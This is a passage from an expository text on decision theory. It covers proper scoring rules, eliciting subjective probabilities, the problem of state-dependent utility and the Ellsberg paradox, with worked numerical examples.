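The logarithmic rule is attractive because, when there are more than two possible outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, the score depends only on the probability given to the one that occurs. Among smooth proper rules, only the logarithmic rule and rescaled versions of it have this property.

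### Every proper rule comes from a curve

There are infinitely many other proper rules, and the same kind of graph can represent them all. It plots Ana's expected score against her belief in rain, which runs from 0 to 1. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.7 scores 0.51 if it stays dry and 0.91 if it rains, so her expected score from that report is a straight line from 0.51 at a belief of 0 to 0.91 at a belief of 1. Each possible report has its own line. The line for 0.9 is steeper and runs from 0.19 to 0.99.

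Under the quadratic rule, someone who believes the probability is p and reports it honestly has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p). On the same graph, this is a curve that falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at p = 1. The line for a report of 0.7 touches the curve at p = 0.7 and lies below it everywhere else. If Ana believes 0.7 but reports 0.9, her expected score is the height of the 0.9 line at p = 0.7, which is 0.75. An honest report would have put her on the curve, with an expected score of 0.79.

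The argument works for any convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards. Choose such a curve G, draw the line that touches it at q, and read off the heights where the line meets the two edges of the graph. These are the scores for a report of q:

score if it rains = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

score if it stays dry = G(q) − qG′(q)

where G′ is the slope. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so honesty is always at least as good as any other report. If part of the curve is straight, the beliefs along that part share a line, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The converse also holds. Under any proper rule, an honest person is always on the highest available line, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex. For the logarithmic rule the curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

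John McCarthy stated this result in 1956 without proving it. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) quotes his remark that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve". *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to generalise the result, and Savage published his own version the same year. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extended it to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity and allowed for infinite penalties.

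### One report, many bets

A scored report is equivalent to a large number of bets. Suppose the neighbour offers Ana 100 tickets, each of which pays £2 if it rains. The first costs 1p, the second 3p, the third 5p, and so on up to £1.99. If Ana believes the probability of rain is 0.7, each ticket is worth £1.40 to her, so she buys the first 70, the last of which costs £1.39. Their prices in pence are the first 70 odd numbers, which add up to 70², or 4,900, so she spends £49. If it rains she collects £140 and makes £91, and if it stays dry she loses £49.

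Suppose he also gives her £100 on a dry day, however many tickets she has bought. This doesn't change how many she should buy, and she ends up with £91 if it rains and £51 if it doesn't. These are the quadratic scores for a report of 0.7, in units of £100. Reporting 0.7 is therefore like telling the neighbour to buy her every ticket that costs less than 70 per cent of its prize, and no others. Schlag and colleagues describe a smoother version, in which the price rises continuously until the person stops buying.

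Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that, under some technical conditions, every proper rule is a mixture of simple bets like these. Each bet has a threshold probability, and a person should accept the bet if her own probability is higher. The rules differ only in the size of the stake at each threshold. In the quadratic rule, the stake is the same at every threshold. In the logarithmic rule, the stake at threshold c is proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)). It is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5 and grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, which is why the rule's penalties are unlimited. A rule is strictly proper if there is something at stake in every interval of thresholds, however narrow.

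The umbrella decision was a bet with a single threshold, so the neighbour could learn from it only that Ana's probability was at least one half. A scored report is much more precise because it covers all the thresholds at once. But it measures her belief no more directly than betting does, and anything that would distort her bets can also distort her report.

Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why anyone should care about proper rules. Ana will use her belief about rain for decisions she can't yet foresee, such as whether to drive or accept a bet. If she judges the belief by how well those decisions are likely to turn out, averaged over the ones she might face, she is scoring it with a proper rule. The decisions she expects determine which proper rule she is using. This seems a better reason to prefer squared error to absolute error than any intuition about closeness to the truth, though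 it will appeal only to people who value beliefs for guiding action.

An honest report is best under every strictly proper rule, so in theory the choice of rule doesn't matter for eliciting a belief, but it can change how forecasters rank. Suppose it rains on one day in ten, and one forecaster always says 0.01 while another always says 0.25. The first has the better average score under the quadratic rule (0.902 against 0.888), but the second does better under the logarithmic rule (−0.40 against −0.47), which heavily penalizes a forecast of 0.01 when it rains. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences in ranking can persist however much data there is.

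### What happens if Ana is cautious with money

So far Ana has been trying to maximise her expected score, which is the same as her expected utility only if every extra penny is worth the same to her. Suppose instead that she values her winnings at their square root, as she did with the £100 ticket, and that she now believes in rain to degree 0.8. The neighbour uses the quadratic rule with a top payment of £1. Her expected utility from reporting q is

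0.8√(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.2√(1 − q²)

At the best report, a small change in q gains her as much in one kind of weather as it loses her in the other:

0.8(1 − q)/√(1 − (1 − q)²) = 0.2q/√(1 − q²)

Squaring both sides and tidying up gives

16(1 − q)³(1 + q) = q³(2 − q)

and the solution is q ≈ 0.737. She does best to report about 0.74.

An honest report of 0.8 would pay her 96p if it rained and 36p if it didn't. If she reports 0.74 instead, she gets about 3p less if it rains and 9p more if it doesn't. Her average payment falls slightly, from 84p to 83.6p, but her expected utility rises from 0.904 to 0.907. In general, the odds she reports are the odds she believes, multiplied by the value to her of an extra penny if it rains and divided by its value if it stays dry. She believes the odds of rain are 4 to 1, and an extra penny is worth about 0.7 times as much to her if it rains, because she has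 more money then, so she reports odds of about 2.8 to 1.

Under the quadratic rule, a cautious person therefore reports a probability closer to one half than the one she believes, unless she believes exactly one half or is certain either way. The neighbour can't tell from the report alone whether it came from a cautious Ana who believes 0.8 or from someone who believes 0.74 and values every penny equally.

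If he knew that Ana values money by its square root, he could pay her the square of each score, and she would then value the payments at the scores themselves, but he usually doesn't know this. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof that no formula with fixed money payments makes honesty the best policy for every attitude to risk. They also report a result of Armantier and Treich that qualifies the usual advice to keep the stakes small. If Ana applies the square root to her winnings alone, she still says 0.74 when the top payment is cut from £100 to £1, because her gains and losses in utility shrink in the same proportion. Small stakes help only if people become relatively more cautious as the amounts grow, which is true of someone who applies the square root to her whole wealth.

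Another approach, from Offerman and colleagues, is to measure the distortion and correct for it. The neighbour first asks Ana to report probabilities for dice throws, where he knows the chances. If she reports 0.74 for an outcome with a chance of 0.8, he can read a later report of 0.74 for rain as 0.8. This works as long as she distorts her weather and dice reports in the same way.

### Paying in chances

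The binarised scoring rule removes the problem by fixing the prize. The neighbour will pay Ana either £10 or nothing, and her quadratic score is her chance of getting the £10. If she reports 0.8, she has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if it rains and a 36 per cent chance if it stays dry. Since she believes the probability of rain is 0.8, her overall chance is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 per cent. Reporting 0.74 would reduce it to 83.6 per cent. She wants the best chance of the prize, however cautious she is with money. This method can't use the full logarithmic rule, because a score must lie between 0 and 1 to serve as a chance.

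The origin of this idea is unclear. Cedric Smith proposed it in 1961 and said he had adapted it from Savage's 1954 book, but in 1971 Savage credited Smith.

The calculation assumes that Ana multiplies her own degree of belief in rain by the known chances in the lottery, as if both were the same kind of quantity. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, calls this subjective-objective reduction, and shows that the binarised quadratic rule is reliable at every scale of payment only if it holds. But Ana might not think this way. If she prefers a steady 80 per cent chance in any weather to 96 per cent on a wet day and 36 per cent on a dry day, she will again move her report towards one half, for a reason unrelated to how she values money.

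### The matching probability

Ana's matching probability for rain is the known chance at which she is indifferent between betting on the roulette wheel and betting on rain. But if the neighbour just asks her for it, she has no particular reason to tell the truth.

A random draw can be used to elicit Ana's probability of rain. She names a number r, and the neighbour then draws a chance c at random between 0 and 1. If c is above r, she plays a lottery that gives her the prize with chance c. Otherwise she gets the prize if it rains. Suppose her degree of belief that it will rain is 0.7. If she says 0.6 and he draws 0.65, she has to play a lottery with a 65 per cent chance of winning when she would rather bet on rain. If she says 0.8 and he draws 0.75, she has to bet on rain when she would rather play the lottery. She avoids both mistakes by saying 0.7. Schlag and colleagues trace this design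 to Ducharme and Donnell in 1973. The design adapts Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's procedure for finding the lowest price a seller will accept.

If every value of c is equally likely, her overall chance of winning is

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2

This is the quadratic rule with the penalty for misreporting cut in half. Healy shows that the presentation matters, because the same payments can be set out as a list of 100 separate choices. In row 1, Ana chooses between £8 if it rains and a 1 per cent chance of £8. In row 2 the chance is 2 per cent, and so on to 100. The neighbour then picks one row at random and carries out her choice. Ana can see, without multiplying her belief by anything, that taking the option she likes less in any row leaves her worse off if he picks that row and no better off if he picks another.

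The list therefore requires less of her than the binarised rule, and in theory it is the better design. It still relies on her considering each row as though it were the only one and switching from rain to the lottery just once. Neither method corrects the error that arises if the prize is worth more to her on a dry day. In the earlier example, her belief of 0.7 would still come out as 0.625.

Healy defines having a belief of p in an event as being indifferent between receiving a prize if the event occurs and receiving the same prize with probability p. On that definition, the matching probability always equals the belief. But if the belief is a state that helps to explain the indifference, 0.625 is the wrong answer.

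### Savage's own doubts

Savage's paper on scoring rules came out in December 1971, a month after his death. Its first nine sections are mathematical, and the tenth and last is about practice. Sono's Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), quotes most of the tenth section in the original English. Savage admitted he had done no practical work in the area, but he thought the mathematics would be misleading without some account of the difficulties.

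One of them concerns the size of the payments. Large payments encourage an expert to think hard, but also to report numbers that partly reflect how he values money. Savage hoped that small or symbolic payments, on top of the usual fee, would be enough. He was more pessimistic about eliciting very small probabilities, such as the chance of a particular disaster. Under the quadratic rule, for example, if Ana thinks something has a chance of one in a million and reports zero, she loses on average a millionth of a millionth of the top payment. Even if the top payment is £1 million, that is a ten-thousandth of a penny.

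Asking about many similar cases at once doesn't help much either. Savage was willing to say that about two of the next million American births would be quadruplets. But a specialist asked about the Smiths' expected baby would take into account that Mrs Smith is a twin and very young, and there is no practical way to count quadruplets in many cases like hers.

No formula can score a forecast if people act on it in a way that keeps them from learning the outcome. If a geologist tells an oil company that there is probably no oil at a certain spot, and the company doesn't drill, nobody finds out whether he was right, "precisely because of his advice". The same problem arises when a surgeon decides against an operation or a college turns a student away.

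Savage suggested giving the geologist a small share of the company's profits and losses, on the understanding that the company will use his probabilities in all its decisions. He then has no reason to misstate them, even about wells that nobody drills, because a false report can only lead the company to decisions he expects to be worse. Savage saw that this was idealised. Managers have other things to consider, and an expert who hopes for promotion wants to appear good at his job as well as be good at it, which can affect his answers under any scoring rule.

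An expert may also misreport his probabilities because of how the listener treats them. If you notice that your expert tends to be optimistic, you may start to correct his figures. If he suspects this, he may adjust them in advance, and then, Savage wrote, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition". A student competing for a single prize may also do better by exaggerating her probabilities, because she wants the best chance of coming top, which isn't always the same as the highest expected score.

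Savage also doubted that most people would understand a rule stated using logarithms, or even squares, and recommended tables or graphs instead. He thought the exact formula would matter little to someone who understood that honesty paid best, if the stakes were high enough to hold her attention. But the formula could affect where she put her effort. If the payment hardly changes when a match ends in a draw, she has little reason to think carefully about the probability of a draw.

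Savage thought scoring rules might help people work out their own probabilities, which he said was "by no means easy". Opinions are vague, and people often change their first answer a good deal when they see what it implies. Those who had experimented on themselves generally felt that practice helped them find their probabilities more quickly and accurately. Savage conceded that this would be hard to test and was hard even to state precisely. Part of the difficulty is that an answer can be accurate only if there is already a belief for it to match. If Ana says 0.6 at first and 0.7 after an hour with a table of payments, she may have discovered what she believed all along or made up her mind during the hour, and the neighbour would pay her the same either way.

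## Can different beliefs explain the same choices?

Ana's belief of 0.7 came out as 0.625 when money was worth more to her on a dry day. Economists call it state-dependent utility when the value of money varies like this with the outcome. It is harder to correct for than ordinary caution about money, because offering Ana more bets on the weather doesn't help the neighbour.

Suppose Ana thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as not. If it rains she will have to take taxis all day, so an extra pound will be worth twice as much to her as on a dry day. The neighbour asks for her fair price, x, for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If she buys the ticket, she gains 1 − x on a wet day and loses x on a dry one, so the price is fair when

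0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × 1 × x

and x is 2/3. He concludes that she thinks rain is twice as likely as a dry day.

Clara, who lives next door, believes in rain to degree 2/3, and a pound is worth the same to her in any weather. She names the same price as Ana. Two other methods also fail to tell the women apart, because Ana reports 2/3 under the quadratic rule and is indifferent between the ticket and the roulette wheel when 2/3 of the slots win. All three methods give 2/3 for Ana, which is not her actual degree of belief.

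Whether Ana likes rain doesn't by itself affect the belief we infer from her choices. If a wet day makes her equally miserable however much money she has, it lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they compare. Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that adding a constant to all the utilities in one state doesn't change the inferred belief. The weather causes a problem only if extra money is worth more or less to her on wet days than on dry ones.

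### Why more bets don't help

Ana and Clara would agree about every other bet on the weather too. Suppose someone's probability for each state s is p(s), and a prize x has utility u(x, s) for her in that state. Choose any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the probabilities by these numbers, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Then divide the utilities in each state by the same k(s):

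q(s) = k(s) × p(s) / K, where K is the sum of k(s) × p(s) over all the states

v(x, s) = u(x, s) / k(s)

In each state, the product of probability and utility has been divided by K. The expected utility of every act is divided by K too, so the acts stay in the same order. To get Clara's probabilities and utilities from Ana's, let k be 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather. Ana's probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 become 1 and 1/2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3, and the value of a pound becomes 1 in both kinds of weather.

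The numbers k(s) can be anything above zero, so the choices put almost no limit on the belief. Someone with Clara's preferences might give rain a probability of 0.01, if a pound were worth 198 times as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could even describe everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs, with every state equally probable, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to what they want.

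A person can refuse to bet on an event at any price and still believe it will happen. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert in a distant country who is convinced that a certain candidate will win. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards, so she won't pay anything for a ticket that pays out if he wins. A foreigner who relied on her bets would conclude that the candidate had no chance.

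Ana's desires are easier to recover from her choices than her beliefs are. Dividing all the utilities in one state by the same positive number doesn't change how she ranks prizes in that state, or how cautious she is about gambles between them. Her choices can therefore show that she would value a second £50 on a wet day less than the first, but not how much she values £50 on a wet day compared with £50 on a dry day.

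This is harmless if the neighbour wants only to predict which bets on the weather Ana will accept, because he can treat her as another Clara and never make a mistake. But if he is planning a garden party and wants her opinion of the weather, 2/3 is the wrong answer. Tsakas gives the example of research on wishful thinking, which often finds that people overestimate the chances of political events they would like. If supporters of a party also value money more when their party wins, their bets will overstate its chances even if their beliefs are free of wishful thinking. Hidden stakes have a similar effect. An investor who already owns shares in a company may bet against it as insurance, which will make her look more pessimistic than she is.

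### What Savage's axioms exclude

Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about the problem, using the case of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Savage's axioms do exclude some forms of state-dependence. In one of Baccelli's versions of the case, Mr Smith thinks the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed. If his wife lives, the value of money to him is simply its amount. If she dies, he will become cautious, and its value will be the square root of the amount. He can choose a ticket that pays if the operation fails, or one that pays if it succeeds and he also wins a one-in-five draw, which has a probability of 1/10. With a prize of £100, the first ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the second. With a prize of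 £9, the values are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he takes the first. This breaks Savage's fourth axiom, that the size of the prize must not change which event someone would rather bet on. Mr Smith isn't being irrational, but an investigator who sees the reversal at least has a reason not to read his bets as beliefs. If he would instead give up worldly things after her death and prefer less money to more, he would break the third axiom.

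The investigator would get no such warning if every pound would be worth half as much to him if he were widowed. He would satisfy all seven axioms, as Ana does, and the investigator would calculate a precise but mistaken probability.

Savage dealt with umbrellas by describing results more fully, but the same approach does not work with money here. It would make "£100 with his wife alive" and "£100 as a widower" two different prizes. Savage's method needs a prize that the investigator can attach to either event, and nobody can promise Mr Smith £100 with his wife alive if the operation fails.

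Ramsey's coin doesn't remove the difficulty either. If Ana doesn't care whether she gets £100 on heads or on tails, her degree of belief in heads may be 1/2, but it may also be 1/3 if £100 is worth twice as much to her on heads as on tails. Ramsey ruled this out by requiring the coin to be ethically neutral. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, objects that this mostly assumes the problem away. The assumption is easy to accept for a coin but much harder for rain or a wife's survival, which are the events whose probabilities the investigator wants.

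### Dollars and yen

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in which nobody has strong feelings about the event. Suppose that at noon tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen, and Ana can exchange as much money as she likes. An American offers her a choice of three tickets, one for each rate. Each ticket pays $30 if its rate occurs and nothing otherwise, and she doesn't mind which one she gets. He concludes that she thinks the three rates are equally likely.

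A Japanese colleague offers her tickets that pay ¥3,000. This is worth $30 if the rate is 100, $24 if it is 125 and $20 if it is 150, so she prefers the first ticket to the second and the second to the third. If he assumes that ¥3,000 is the same prize at every rate, he has to explain her preferences by her beliefs. Her probabilities must then be in the proportion 30 to 24 to 20:

| Yen to the dollar | Value of ¥3,000 | Probability from dollar tickets | Probability from yen tickets |
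|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 125 | $24 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 150 | $20 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

Ana hasn't contradicted herself, since every ticket in yen is equivalent to some ticket in dollars. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies, and his theorem gives exactly one set of probabilities for each currency. Each set is unique only under the assumption that every prize has the same utility in every state, and his theorem doesn't determine which prizes meet that assumption.

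The American seems to have the better case if Ana shops in dollars. But he has to learn that separately, and it may not be enough. Shop prices may depend on the exchange rate, and then neither a dollar nor a yen is worth the same to her at all three rates.

### Imaginary choices

The odds at which Ana bets are the odds she believes multiplied by the relative value of money to her in the two outcomes. The neighbour can observe only the product, so he needs another way to find one of the factors.

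Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 using the preferences people would have if they were told the probabilities of the states. The neighbour might ask Ana to imagine that the chance of rain is known to be 1/5, and to say what she would then pay for the £1 ticket. If she says 33p, she would be betting at odds of 1 to 2 when the odds of rain were 1 to 4, so money must be worth twice as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Her actual price of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. Dividing by two gives even odds, so her degree of belief is 1/2.

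The neighbour can't actually make this offer, because Ana has her own opinion about tomorrow and can't exchange it for another. He has to take her word for what she would do, but then he could also ask her how likely she thinks rain is and take her word for that. One possible reason not to is that people know more about what money is worth to them than about their own probabilities, though this would need evidence. According to Baccelli, Robert Nau drew the opposite conclusion in 2001. Nau held that true probability makes sense only as a basic notion that people reveal by telling us, with nothing to back up what they say.

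Karni later suggested a method with real payments. It assumes an upper limit to how much any sum of money could be worth to a person in each state, and its estimate of her belief gets closer as the payments grow. Tsakas objects that the payments would have to be enormous or hypothetical.

### Events that people can influence

Jacques Drèze noticed in 1961 that we can learn more from a person's choices when they can affect the event. Suppose Ben is playing a tennis match and could lose on purpose as easily as he could try to win. A sponsor offers him £20 if he wins and £40 if he loses, and he doesn't care whether he wins or loses. He feels the same about £30 for winning and £60 for losing. An extra £10 if he wins is therefore worth as much to him as an extra £20 if he loses, so a pound is worth twice as much to him if he wins. We can't use ordinary bets to compare what money is worth in different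 states, because a bettor who can't influence the result never has to decide which result she would rather have.

Economists call this situation moral hazard and usually try to keep it out of their experiments. It can't serve as a remedy when people have no influence over the event, as with the weather or an operation that is already over but whose result nobody has announced. It also changes what the investigator is measuring, because the probability that Ben will win now depends on what Ben decides to do.

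### New information

Jay Lu's method, published in 2019, uses the way choices vary as people receive new information. Take a surgeon who sees a scan of each patient before deciding whether to operate. Suppose the scan looks bad for 80 per cent of patients who have a certain disease and 20 per cent of those who don't, and she operates whenever it looks bad. An investigator who never sees the scans finds that she operates on 38 per cent of patients. If x is her degree of belief, before seeing a scan, that a patient has the disease, then

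0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.38

and x is 0.3. She may think it far worse to miss a case than to operate needlessly, but that doesn't affect the calculation, because how often the scans look bad has nothing to do with her values.

The calculation assumes that she expects bad scans about as often as they occur. If she is wrong about this, the investigator will have found the belief she should have. Tsakas mainly objects that the method needs many independent cases. Hospitals and banks have them, but nobody can collect several hundred decisions about one patient's recovery or the next presidential election.

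### A proxy

Tsakas's own method is designed for events that happen once. Suppose a serious illness has completely paralysed a man, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She would get more out of money if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are a poor guide to what she believes. For example, she might be indifferent about paying £10,000 for an insurance policy that pays £100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks the probability that he will recover is 0.9. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, that probability is about 0.82.

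Now suppose he takes part in a trial of a new drug, and he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug and a 50 per cent chance of getting a placebo. Neither he nor his wife knows which. We ask her for the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if he got the drug, on the understanding that the bet is off unless he recovers. The bet now counts only in a world where he is well. If a pound is worth w to her in that world, and she believes to degree 0.8 that he got the drug if he recovers, her fair price x satisfies

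0.8 × w × (1 − x) = 0.2 × w × x

so w cancels and x is 0.8. A second bet, which is off unless he remains paralysed, gives 0.4 in the same way.

Her overall probability that he got the drug has to be 0.5, because that is the chance the doctors gave her. If r is her overall degree of belief that he will recover,

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. She therefore gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 to his getting the drug and recovering, which leaves 0.05 for his getting the placebo and recovering. The placebo has a probability of 0.5, so if he got it she thinks his chance is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10. A placebo does nothing, so 0.10 is also her degree of belief that he would have recovered without the trial.

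This method is ingenious and needs only two bets, but it relies on some assumptions. Once the wife knows whether her husband is well, she must not care whether he had the drug, which would be false if it had unpleasant side effects. The placebo must not change his chance of recovery. She must also believe that he had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug. If she suspects the doctors of favouring him and puts that chance at 60 per cent, the same two answers mean that she believes he would recover without the drug to degree 0.25, not 0.10. Finally, she must think that the drug makes a difference. Her bets can test only this last assumption, and only if the first one holds.

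The method also works badly if she thinks the drug makes only a small difference. With answers of 0.52 and 0.48, her overall degree of belief in his recovery would be 0.5, but with 0.52 and 0.49 it would be 0.33.

Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable. When economists can't defend an assumption about the variable that interests them, they look for another variable for which the assumption is more believable. Similarly, an investigator who worries about side effects can choose a different proxy, such as a harmless gene that half of all men carry and makes recovery more likely. This flexibility is the method's main advantage over assuming that money is worth the same in every state.

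### Are choices ever enough?

Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution to the problem must use preferences that go beyond choices. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method uses such preferences, because it relies on imaginary probabilities. Drèze's method uses only choices, but it is incomplete because it covers only events that someone can influence. The proxy looks like a counterexample, because the wife only accepts or refuses ordinary bets.

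However, the rescaling argument applies to her as well. There are now four states, since he may recover or not and may have had the drug or the placebo. We can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number and divide the utilities to match without changing any of her choices, so her bets alone fit any belief that gives all four states a positive probability. Tsakas avoids this by assuming that, once she knows whether her husband has recovered, money is worth the same to her with the drug as with the placebo. The multiplier for each outcome must then be the same with either treatment. This leaves only the ratio between the multipliers for recovery and non-recovery unknown, and the doctors' 50 per cent determines it.

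So Baccelli's claim is too strong if it means that the person must report imaginary preferences. But it is still true that choices determine a belief only with the help of something those choices can't confirm. In the proxy method, that is the investigator's judgment about what the wife cares about. This judgment is often well founded. Most of us would be confident that she cares about her husband's recovery and not about which pill he took, but we wouldn't have learned that from her bets.

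Baccelli revised his position in the 2019 paper, where he argues that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify a person's beliefs even when that person has no influence over the event. He also argues that the problem is less severe for people who don't maximise expected utility. In his view, these points make the problem more complicated, but no less embarrassing for those who want to base beliefs on behaviour alone.

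### The same preferences under a different rule

Everyone discussed so far has combined beliefs with desires by multiplying them and adding the results. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that if we use a different rule, the same preferences also fit belief numbers that break the laws of probability.

Take Ana's original decision about the umbrella, when she believed in rain to degree 0.7. Multiply each of her probabilities by 9 and add 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. Rain gets 7.3 and no rain gets 3.7. These add up to 11, although it is certain that one or the other will happen and certainty gets only 10, so the new numbers are not probabilities even on a stretched scale. The new rule is to subtract 1 from each belief number before multiplying it by the utility:

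Taking the umbrella: 6.3 × 5 + 2.7 × 5 = 45

Leaving it: 6.3 × 0 + 2.7 × 10 = 27

These are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 3. Every other act's expected utility is also nine times as large, so she makes the same choices.

Zynda's example undermines a popular philosophical argument that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The argument starts from the premise that her preferences satisfy certain axioms, which let us represent her as having probabilities. It then concludes that her degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, but Zynda's example shows that this last step assumes the expected utility rule. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further and argue that representation theorems can neither tell us what degrees of belief are nor justify requiring them to be probabilities.

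Zynda also suggested that if both sets of numbers described the same person, only the features common to all such sets could be real. In his view, the sets share only the person's ranking of events by how likely she thinks they are, so degree of belief "becomes a purely ordinal notion".

Elliott thinks this conclusion is a mistake, and a simple example supports him. Ana can choose either £1 if it rains or £2 if it doesn't. If she values every pound equally, she should choose the first only if her probability of rain is above 2/3. She ranks rain as more likely than no rain whether her probability is 0.6 or 0.7, but she chooses the £2 option at 0.6 and the £1 option at 0.7. Zynda's rule gives the same result, so on either rule her choice depends on more than the order of her beliefs.

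Treating only what all the numbers have in common as real would also rule out too much, because even the order of Ana's probabilities would not count as real. We could record how strongly she doubts each event by subtracting her probability from 1, and have the rule subtract that number from 1 again before multiplying. Rain would get 0.3 instead of 0.7, and no rain would get 0.7 instead of 0.3. Her choices would stay the same, but the order of the numbers would be reversed.

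Elliott compares this to the law that force equals mass times acceleration. If we measure mass in pounds, acceleration in some invented unit and force in negative newtons, we need a different formula, but the physical relationship is the same. We can even copy Zynda's transformation. Multiply every mass in kilograms by 9 and add 1, so that 2 kilograms becomes 19. The law is now

force = (new mass number − 1) × acceleration / 9

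and at an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared the force is 18 × 3 / 9 = 6 newtons, as before. Nobody would conclude that masses have an order and nothing else. The number for mass has a meaning only together with the formula that uses it, and Elliott says the same of belief numbers, utilities and the decision rule. Changing one of them and adjusting another to compensate gives a new description of the same person.

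This seems to me the right answer to the purely ordinal view, but it doesn't restore the argument that Zynda attacked. Elliott accepts that no representation theorem can show that someone has the beliefs and desires it assigns to her. He assumes that beliefs and desires together produce preferences, much as a physicist assumes that mass and velocity determine momentum, and uses the theorem to explain what the numbers mean.

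### Which differences are only notation?

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a later draft on Elliott's website, explains why Ana and Clara are not one person described in two ways, even though the comparison with physics might suggest that they are. Two descriptions differ only in notation if fixed conversions translate the belief numbers and utilities of one into those of the other. Zynda's numbers pass this test, since 0.7 always becomes 7.3. So do numbers that we get by raising 10 to the power of each probability, although we then have to multiply them where we would have added the probabilities. We can convert lengths in the same way. Rods of 2 and 3 metres become 100 and 1,000, and laying them end to end gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, which stands for 5 metres.

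Ana's beliefs can't be converted into Clara's in this way. Ana gives rain and no rain 1/2 each, and Clara gives them 2/3 and 1/3, so a fixed conversion would have to turn 1/2 into both 2/3 and 1/3. Their utilities don't match either, because the value of a pound depends on the weather for Ana but not for Clara. If beliefs are real states that help to produce choices, the two women have different psychologies and happen to bet alike. Those who regard probabilities only as a way to summarise preferences would say there is no such difference.

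The draft also discusses people who adjust for risk. Suppose Dan believes in rain to degree 0.8 but gives it a weight of only 0.7 when he decides, because he is wary of gambles. If he adjusts his other beliefs too, so that all the weights fit together like probabilities, he will make the same choices as someone who believes in rain to degree 0.7 and makes no adjustment. On the usual reading, Dan has a belief and a separate attitude to risk, but his choices don't reveal how much each contributes to the 0.7.

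## What if no single probability fits a person's choices?

Many different beliefs could explain Ana's bets on rain, but for some other events, no probability fits the bets that people make.

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but nobody says how many there are of each. Someone will draw one ball at random. Ana chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D:

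| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| C | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| D | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often choose A and D. Suppose Ana does too, and that her probability for red is 1/3. She prefers betting on red to betting on black, so her probability for black must be below 1/3. But she also prefers betting on black or yellow, which has a probability of 2/3, to betting on red or yellow. Her probability for red or yellow must then be below 2/3, so her probability for yellow is below 1/3 and her probability for black is above 1/3. No single probability for black therefore fits both choices.

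The way Ana values money can't explain her choices, because the prize is always £100. They would still be inconsistent with maximising expected utility even if £100 were worth more to her with one colour than with another. Moving from A and B to C and D adds £100 to both bets if the ball is yellow, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Ana breaks Savage's second axiom, under which a choice between two acts should not depend on the states in which they have the same result.

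She seems to mind not knowing the odds. With A she knows that 30 balls win, and with D that 60 do. With B the number could be anything from 0 to 60, and with C anything from 30 to 90. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for this shortage of reliable information about how likely an event is.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, though he reported that a similar experiment by John Chipman supported them. He was more impressed that many sensible people kept to their choices after he pointed out the conflict with Savage's axioms, though some changed their minds. Savage himself kept to his choices when Ellsberg last tested him. Many people still preferred red after Ellsberg took one red ball out of the urn, so they weren't just breaking a tie.

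People can violate subjective expected utility theory without choosing at random. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested students and a large panel of Americans and found that most people's choices fitted some utility function but not subjective expected utility. When prices changed, most people responded in the direction the theory predicts, but not by enough.

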